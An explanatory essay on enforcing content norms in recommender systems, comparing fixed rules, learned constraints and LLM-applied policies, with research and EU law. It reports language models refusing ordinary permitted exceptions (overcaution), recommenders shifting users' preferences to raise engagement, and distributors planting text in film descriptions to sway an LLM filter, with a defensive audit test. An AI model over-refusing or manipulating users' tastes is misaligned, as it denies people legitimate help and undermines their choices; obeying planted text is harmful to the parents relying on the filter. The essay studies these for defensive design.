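A language model can in principle use the purpose of a policy to decide a case that the wording does not settle. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park. Another rule bans dogs from a restaurant to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. Its four test cases were a guide dog, which violates only the wording, a squawking parrot, which violates only the purpose, a noisy dog, which violates both, and a customer with no animal.

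These stories had already appeared in published experiments, so a model might have memorised the answers. The researchers therefore wrote new versions after the models' training data ended, and gave either the old or the new set to 115 people and four language models. Wording and purpose both affected the verdicts of the people and of every model, on both sets of stories. People unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories, and all four models shifted in the same direction. This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating answers from their training text.

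*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* provides evidence to the contrary. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models a policy and asked whether to make an exception. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3 per cent would buy it, while the models nearly always refused, as they did in most other scenarios. People also became stricter as the violation grew. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but 90.6 per cent would refuse one 15 miles outside it. The models barely distinguished between the two.

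Part of the difference may come from the tasks. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, while DiSorbo and colleagues asked the model to act against an instruction. The stories about rules also stated the rule's purpose, whereas DiSorbo and colleagues' examples state only the policy. If stating the purpose explains the difference, it would help for a parent to write "no graphic violence, because it gives him nightmares" rather than just the ban. A model could then see why a history documentary with battle paintings might be acceptable. Neither study varied this directly, so it remains a guess.

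Telling a model to reason about ethics did not help much. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to weigh the consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Further training on people's decisions and their explanations worked much better, and OpenAI models trained on 50 explanations also made more human-like decisions in unrelated scenarios. Training on decisions alone was less effective. This supports the objection that IBM's method records a refusal but not the reason for it.

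Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, reports that a prompt can make a model less rigid about rules without training, if it tells the model to classify the rule and weigh the outcomes. The model's agreement with human judgement rose from 80 to 95 per cent, but the test had only 20 scenarios, so this is a gain of three. Models still treated rules rigidly in some later tests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models from seven families declined to help in 75 per cent of cases where someone wanted to get round a rule that was unjust or had lost its justification.

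A model that refuses too many exceptions would block too much on a child's account. It could also block too much by stretching a policy too far, as in the cases of over-association. The first mistake comes from following the policy's wording too closely and the second from departing from it too freely, so an instruction that corrects one may make the other worse.

A model's answers may also vary too little to reflect the norms of individual people. Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's randomness to make its answers vary as much as people's did. Two of the four models still varied significantly less, with a standard deviation of a little under 0.6 compared with 1.16 for people. A model may therefore correctly predict what parents typically think about a film and still be wrong about a parent who disagrees with the majority.

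### Acceptable once, but not every night

Some norms apply to a series of recommendations. Francesca Rossi said she aimed to constrain sequences of actions because of this problem, and VentureBeat gives checking notifications and reading a biased news source as examples of actions that may be harmless once. In the film account, the parent rated the teen romance's unsuitability at 0.2 and would allow it on any one evening, but might object to a teen romance every evening for a month.

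The system cannot learn this from examples of single films. Even if the parent correctly marks each romance as acceptable, the system still produces the month of romances. The parent would have to judge whole weeks, and six films can fill seven evenings in 6⁷ = 279,936 ways.

A fixed rule does better, provided it can use the child's viewing history. The number of frightening films in a week can only range from zero to seven, so "no more than two a week" is short and easy to check. A service could also keep a running total of unsuitability, halving it each night before adding the new film's score. If the child watches a romance every night, the total goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.35 and then 0.375, so a limit of 0.35 would allow three in a row and block the fourth. If the child watches the nature documentary on the fourth night instead, the total falls to 0.175, and a romance the next night would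 bring it to about 0.29, which is within the limit.

A fixed rule can easily count films, but someone has to decide which ones to count, and a rule that counts films labelled Horror would miss the graphic war drama. A written policy such as "not too many upsetting films close together" would include the drama, but a language model applying it would need the child's recent viewing along with each new film, and would have to estimate how many is too many. It may be best for a language model to classify each film as upsetting or not and for a fixed rule to count the upsetting ones.

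A recommender system can count only the viewing history it has. If the child watches two horror films on another service, the first service's weekly count stays at zero.

### Exceptions, questions and revisions

Defenders of static rules reply that exceptions can be added to a rule, and the Reddit evidence suggests that a modest number may correct many of its mistakes. But the parent has to notice each mistake and decide which exception takes priority when two conflict. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs to check for conflicts, and 50 make 1,225.

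A system that learns from examples could instead ask the teacher whenever it is unsure. If it checks 50 new films a week for a child's account and is unsure about 2 per cent of them, the parent gets one question a week. At the same rate, a feed that checks 1,000 posts would produce 20 questions every time it is opened, and few people would answer them. The system also has to decide whether to show doubtful items while it waits for an answer, and holding them all back would block some that are acceptable.

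A system that asks only when unsure also misses its confident mistakes. It could instead ask about any situation that is far from every example it has, but this takes many more questions. With 5,000 examples spread over 7,000 equally common cells, it would initially ask about almost half of the films.

Norms change, and a written policy is easy to revise. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) notes that communities alter their rules as they grow and in response to events. But adding a sentence to a policy can also change verdicts the parent was happy with. A service could run the new version on every film the parent has already judged and show which verdicts would change. For 200 films, this takes 200 calls to the language model, and it doesn't test situations the parent has never considered. With a learned constraint, the examples go out of date. Some of the refusals a parent gave for a child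 of eight will be wrong when the child is eleven, and the examples don't show which ones.

### An experiment that would test generalisation

IBM's experiment tested only whether the system could recover a known table, so a test of generalisation would have to start with real parents and no table. Each parent would judge films for one child and two purposes, such as entertainment and a family evening. The test would then use a sibling and a purpose that were absent from the teaching. Holding back whole combinations of child and purpose matters more than holding back individual films, because a model can handle a new horror film by treating it like the old ones.

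The test films should be ones where judging by appearance and judging by the norm's purpose give different answers, as with the guide dog and the parrot. Half might look forbidden but be harmless, like the silent vampire film, and the other half might look harmless but be films the parent would refuse. They should also be new releases, so that a language model's training text could not include other parents' reviews of them.

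Each parent would have the same amount of time to write a static rule, give examples and write a policy, in random order. The researchers would count over-blocked and under-blocked films separately and ask each parent to judge some films again a month later. If parents reverse 10 per cent of their own verdicts, a method that agrees with them 90 per cent of the time has little room to improve.

To check whose norm the system had learned, the researchers could compare it with a baseline that predicts each parent's verdict from what most of the other parents said, without using that parent's rule, examples or policy. If a language model is no more accurate than this baseline on the films that parents disagree about, it has learned what parents in general think and would have given the same answers without the policy. To test norms about repetition, the researchers would have to ask parents to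 judge a week's viewing as a whole, including weeks made up entirely of films they had individually allowed.

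## Who sets the constraint, who can override it and who can check it

Before a system can learn a norm, somebody has to decide whose norm it should learn. That decision is easy in the film account, because the parent teaches while the child watches, and few people would dispute the parent's right to choose. The decision is harder when an adult watches alone on a service that earns more the longer they watch.

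### Teacher, user, platform and regulator

Four parties can influence a constraint. The teacher supplies the rule, the examples or the policy, and the user receives the recommendations. The platform runs the system and usually profits from reward. A regulator can impose limits that the platform must follow. Burke and colleagues describe similar stakeholders but don't list the teacher separately. In practice, any of the other three parties could be the teacher.

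VentureBeat judged that IBM's method works well for parent and child or doctor and patient, but can be limited when only one user is involved. In the two-person cases, the parent or doctor teaching the constraint doesn't receive the recommendations. A child who enjoys a slasher film may want more of them, but the parent's opinion of slashers stays the same. Parents and doctors also have some recognised authority, though a doctor has less because an adult patient can refuse medical advice.

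A parent's authority shrinks as the child grows up. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. They advise platforms to let minors decide how to engage with a service and to let them reset their recommended feeds "completely and permanently". If a fourteen-year-old resets an account, it is unclear whether the parent's examples should be deleted too. IBM's design stores the child's tastes and the parent's limits as separate sets of weights, so a reset could clear the tastes and keep the limits. If a system had merged them into one model, a reset would probably erase both.

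### When the teacher and the user are the same person

Adults often want limits on their own viewing. Nicholas Mattei of the IBM team told VentureBeat that people might express aims such as seeing more variety or spending less time on their phones. "But if you can express them," he said, "you can also override them." For example, someone who blocks horror during the day can remove the block that night, when it was supposed to help.

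Some evidence suggests that people will accept limits they cannot easily lift. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that let people set screen-time limits on their phones that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. However, a phone can count minutes exactly, while a content filter will sometimes block the wrong thing, so people would have better reasons to want an override.

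A limit that is hard to lift also gives a person's earlier decision priority over a later one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either encourages the system to influence the person in unwanted ways or is too cautious to be practical, with the system doing nothing in many settings.

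VentureBeat's reporter suggested that users could ask a friend or relative to set and control the rules, as some technology executives had tried. Like the parent, the friend doesn't feel the temptation. A friend can also consider reasons for changing a rule, for instance that Alice has recovered. But the friend would learn a good deal about what the user wants to watch, and might not be reachable late at night.

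A milder arrangement would be for the service to apply a stricter setting immediately but a looser one only after a day, if the user still wants it. This is simplest with a static rule, because removing an item from the list is an obvious loosening. A user could gradually loosen a learned constraint by marking a few more films as acceptable each week, or a written policy by adding exceptions that each seem reasonable. To catch this, the service would have to run the old and new versions on the same films and delay any change that allows something the old version blocked.

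### Who chooses the weight

In IBM's demonstration, the parent used a slider to set σ, the weight on reward. Rossi and Mattei describe σ as the system designer's choice. A designer who works for a platform that profits from reward may set it much higher than a parent would. At σ = 0.6, the child's slate from the six films is B, D and F, with a predicted reward of 1.95. At σ = 0.75, the slasher, A, replaces F, and the predicted reward rises 18 per cent to 2.30.

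The platform can have the same effect without moving the slider. If it redefines reward in a way that doubles every film's predicted reward, the slasher's score at σ = 0.6 becomes 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.12. The teen romance scores 0.98, so the slasher replaces it in the slate. Platforms do redefine reward, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. A limit on unsuitability doesn't have this weakness, because no change in reward can make an unsuitable slate comply. A parent who can't see the platform's calculations is therefore safer with a threshold or a budget than with a slider.

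Users seldom learn how much commercial interests affect the recommendations they see. Burke and colleagues found that Spotify says, at the bottom of a help page, that "commercial considerations" may influence its recommendations in some cases. They describe even this much openness as rare.

### What an auditor could test

The four methods differ in what they let an outsider read and in what an auditor would have to test.

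| Method | What an outsider could read | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Static rule | The rule, and its effect on any item with known labels | Whether a listed item ever appears |
| Constrained optimisation | The limit and the risk measured on past data | Whether new slates stay within the limit when someone else scores them |
| Learned constraint | The teacher's examples, but not the reasons for them | Whether the teacher agrees with verdicts on other items |
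| Written policy | The wording, but not every verdict | Whether verdicts match the author's and stay the same when repeated |

A static rule has failed if even one item it blocks appears in the feed. Mozilla's volunteers could therefore find videos that got past YouTube's channel block without access to YouTube's model. This test shows only whether the platform applies the rule, not whether the rule fits the parent's norm.

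The other methods allow for some violations, so an auditor has to estimate how often they happen. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 breaks the constraint, the chance that a random sample of n recommendations contains no violation is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3,000. An auditor who takes ten seconds over each recommendation would need more than eight hours to rule out a rate that high, even if every recommendation passed.

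With an optimised constraint, the auditor also needs independent risk scores, because an audit based on the platform's own risk model would repeat that model's mistakes. The limit applies only to the average risk, so the auditor should also measure risk separately for groups such as children.

Inspecting the examples used to teach a constraint does not show what the model learned from them. The examples may also be private, since a parent's refusals can reveal a lot about a family. A better test is to give the teacher a mixture of films that the model has blocked and allowed, without saying which are which, and compare the teacher's decisions with the model's.

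A written policy is easy to read, but a platform can replace the language model that applies it without changing the policy's text. A parent who reread the policy could not tell that the model had changed. For an auditor to see which verdicts had changed, the platform would need to record which model produced each verdict and have every new model judge the same set of films.

### Authors who adapt to the constraint

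Anything an auditor publishes may also help providers who want to get round the constraint. Burke and colleagues note that platforms may discourage providers from learning how a recommender works, because some would misrepresent their items to gain an advantage, as search-engine spammers have done. They consider it an open question how to share results with providers without helping them do this. One partial solution is to publish the norm and show the details only to auditors. A studio would then know that graphic violence is unwelcome, but not which words in a synopsis trigger the filter.

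Using a language model gives the distributor another way to influence the decision. The distributor probably wrote the film description in the model's prompt, and could include text aimed at the model instead of the viewer, such as a claim that the film has already passed a review. A filter that checks only the studio's name would ignore this text. A service can tell the model to treat the description only as evidence, and can add evidence that the distributor doesn't control, such as images from the film or reports from viewers. An auditor can insert similar text into the description of a film that the model already blocks and see whether the verdict changes. A model that passes this test could still change its verdict in response to untested wording.

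The guarantee from conformal risk control also weakens once distributors learn what gets through and change their descriptions, because new films then no longer resemble the calibration cases.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can also weaken a constraint by changing the user's tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who have them choose more predictably. A system that maximises long-term engagement can increase it by moving users towards those tastes.

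In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to study how recommenders change preferences. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and made users more predictable when their preferences pointed in some directions than in others. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that considered only the next response did the same to a lesser degree.

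The researchers then added to the objective how much users would have valued the same recommendations with their starting preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations were a rough substitute for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
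|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the changed objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender's choices had become worthless by the standards users started with, although engagement was at its highest. The changed objective corrected this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but few platforms would accept it voluntarily.

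A real service cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from users' choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it gave a long-term recommender trained in simulation a total of 7.17 on the three measures, when the true total was 3.36. An auditor with such a model could compare two recommenders, but might badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one. The researchers designed the simulation to reward changing users' preferences, so it doesn't show how often recommenders change them on real platforms.

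If a film service shifts a child's tastes towards horror, the child may complain more, but the parent's limit doesn't change. An adult who sets their own limit has less protection, because once their tastes have shifted, they will sincerely mark more films as acceptable and so loosen the constraint. IBM's method prevents this by fixing the constraint weights after the teaching phase.

Fixing a user's preferences at their starting values also has a drawback, which the later paper by Carroll and colleagues illustrates with a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would come to want more. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. By the third time its total is positive, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that always uses his starting preferences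 doesn't show him any. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when that system first learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a recommender influences a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop under the recommender with how they would develop under a baseline, and sets one limit on the total influence and another on the shift in any single step. These limits resemble the budget α in constrained optimisation, but they apply to changes in the person. The baseline is difficult to choose because a child's tastes, for example, are supposed to change, and the paper acknowledges that the right comparison depends on culture and stage of development.

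An intervention meant to reduce use can lead a recommender to learn how to increase it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that raised the scores of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and the increase lasted several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, learned this from their responses to the campaign, and kept recommending related videos afterwards.

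An auditor who checked only whether the reminders appeared would have called the campaign a success. Auditors need to measure whether the norm achieves its purpose, in this case reducing late-night use, and continue measuring after the intervention ends. Removing items is less likely to cause this effect, because users cannot respond to videos they never see.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act applies to platforms that distribute what their users post, such as YouTube, but not to services that only show films they have licensed. Article 27 (Council of the EU, 2022) requires these platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering recommendations, users must be able to switch between them at any time. For a learned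 constraint, a platform could probably meet the duty to explain by saying that the constraint uses the teacher's examples, but a parent would learn little from that explanation about what the constraint will block.

Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to platforms that the Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, these platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A list of blocked accounts could probably still operate under that option, because using it doesn't involve predicting anything about the user, but a constraint learned from the user's own behaviour might itself count as profiling. Amazon asked the EU court to annul its designation or, failing that,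 to remove obligations that included the option without profiling, according to a court document from CURIA (2025), the court's website.

Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It specifies this outcome but names no categories of harmful content, so in Kaplow's terms the duty is a standard. Its one fixed prohibition bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. But platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so protections that depend on age may miss some children.

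The Commission's 2025 guidelines name categories of content, including content that promotes unrealistic beauty standards or dieting, glorifies or trivialises mental health problems, or shows distressing violence. Like a written policy, these descriptions need interpretation. The guidelines add that such content is a particular risk when minors encounter it repeatedly, so a platform that judged each post separately would miss part of the problem. For search, they suggest a static rule that blocks particular words, hashtags and emojis. The list of blocked terms can be long, and the guidelines mention a collection of more than 3,500 terms used by drug traffickers.

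In its guidelines, the European Commission also asks platforms to prioritise what minors explicitly choose or reject over preferences inferred from their clicks and viewing time. *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025) describes following the guidelines as voluntary. The Commission uses them to assess whether a platform meets Article 28, but following them doesn't guarantee compliance with the article.

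Very large platforms must also assess the risks their services create at least once a year, including those from the design of their recommenders, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that they must mitigate those risks. The law firm Freshfields explains that auditors then evaluate whether the measures are adequate and effective. National regulators and the Commission can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the platform tested it, and approved researchers can obtain data. These powers matter most for learned constraints and written policies, which outsiders cannot check by reading alone.

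### Fixed prohibitions first, judgement afterwards

When a minor reports a post, the Commission's guidelines advise platforms to remove it permanently from that minor's recommendations and to make similar posts less visible. This combines a fixed rule that removes the reported post with a model that estimates which other posts are similar and lowers their rank.

The film account shows why a parent might combine a ban with the learned constraint. With the slider alone, the slate of B, D and F appeared only for σ between about 0.57 and 0.67. If the parent first bans the slasher by title and the learned constraint ranks the other five films, the same slate appears from 0.57 to 0.80, so a random setting is more than twice as likely to produce it. The ban also protects against a change in the definition of reward. At σ = 0.6, doubling every predicted reward no longer alters the slate.

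This arrangement also avoids a problem that Rossi and Mattei left open, which is how to compare a set of rules with a learned model. The two don't need a common scale, because the system applies the fixed rule before the model ranks anything.

However, the ranking stage cannot restore a film that the fixed rule has removed, so the rule suits accounts, titles and reported items better than genres. Keeping the list that narrow takes discipline, because adding an entry after every complaint is easier than improving the model, and the list may gradually become a broad ban again.

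Two filters may also provide less protection than their separate results suggest, because the films that a list misses may be the ones a language model finds hardest. A distributor who files a slasher under Thriller may also write it a harmless synopsis. If the list catches half of the unwanted films, the two filters together catch 90 per cent only if the model catches 80 per cent of the rest. Together they can also remove more harmless films than either would alone. If each wrongly removes 5 per cent of harmless films and their mistakes are independent, together they remove almost 10 per cent.

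A regulator, a platform and a parent might all add to the list of prohibitions. The platform could use it to exclude a rival studio's films, and the parent would see only that those films never appeared. Each entry should therefore show who added it and who can remove it. A simple policy would let any of the three add an entry, but only the one who added it could remove it. This would stop the platform from lifting the parent's ban on a slasher film, but the parent would need a way to appeal a ban that the platform had added by mistake.
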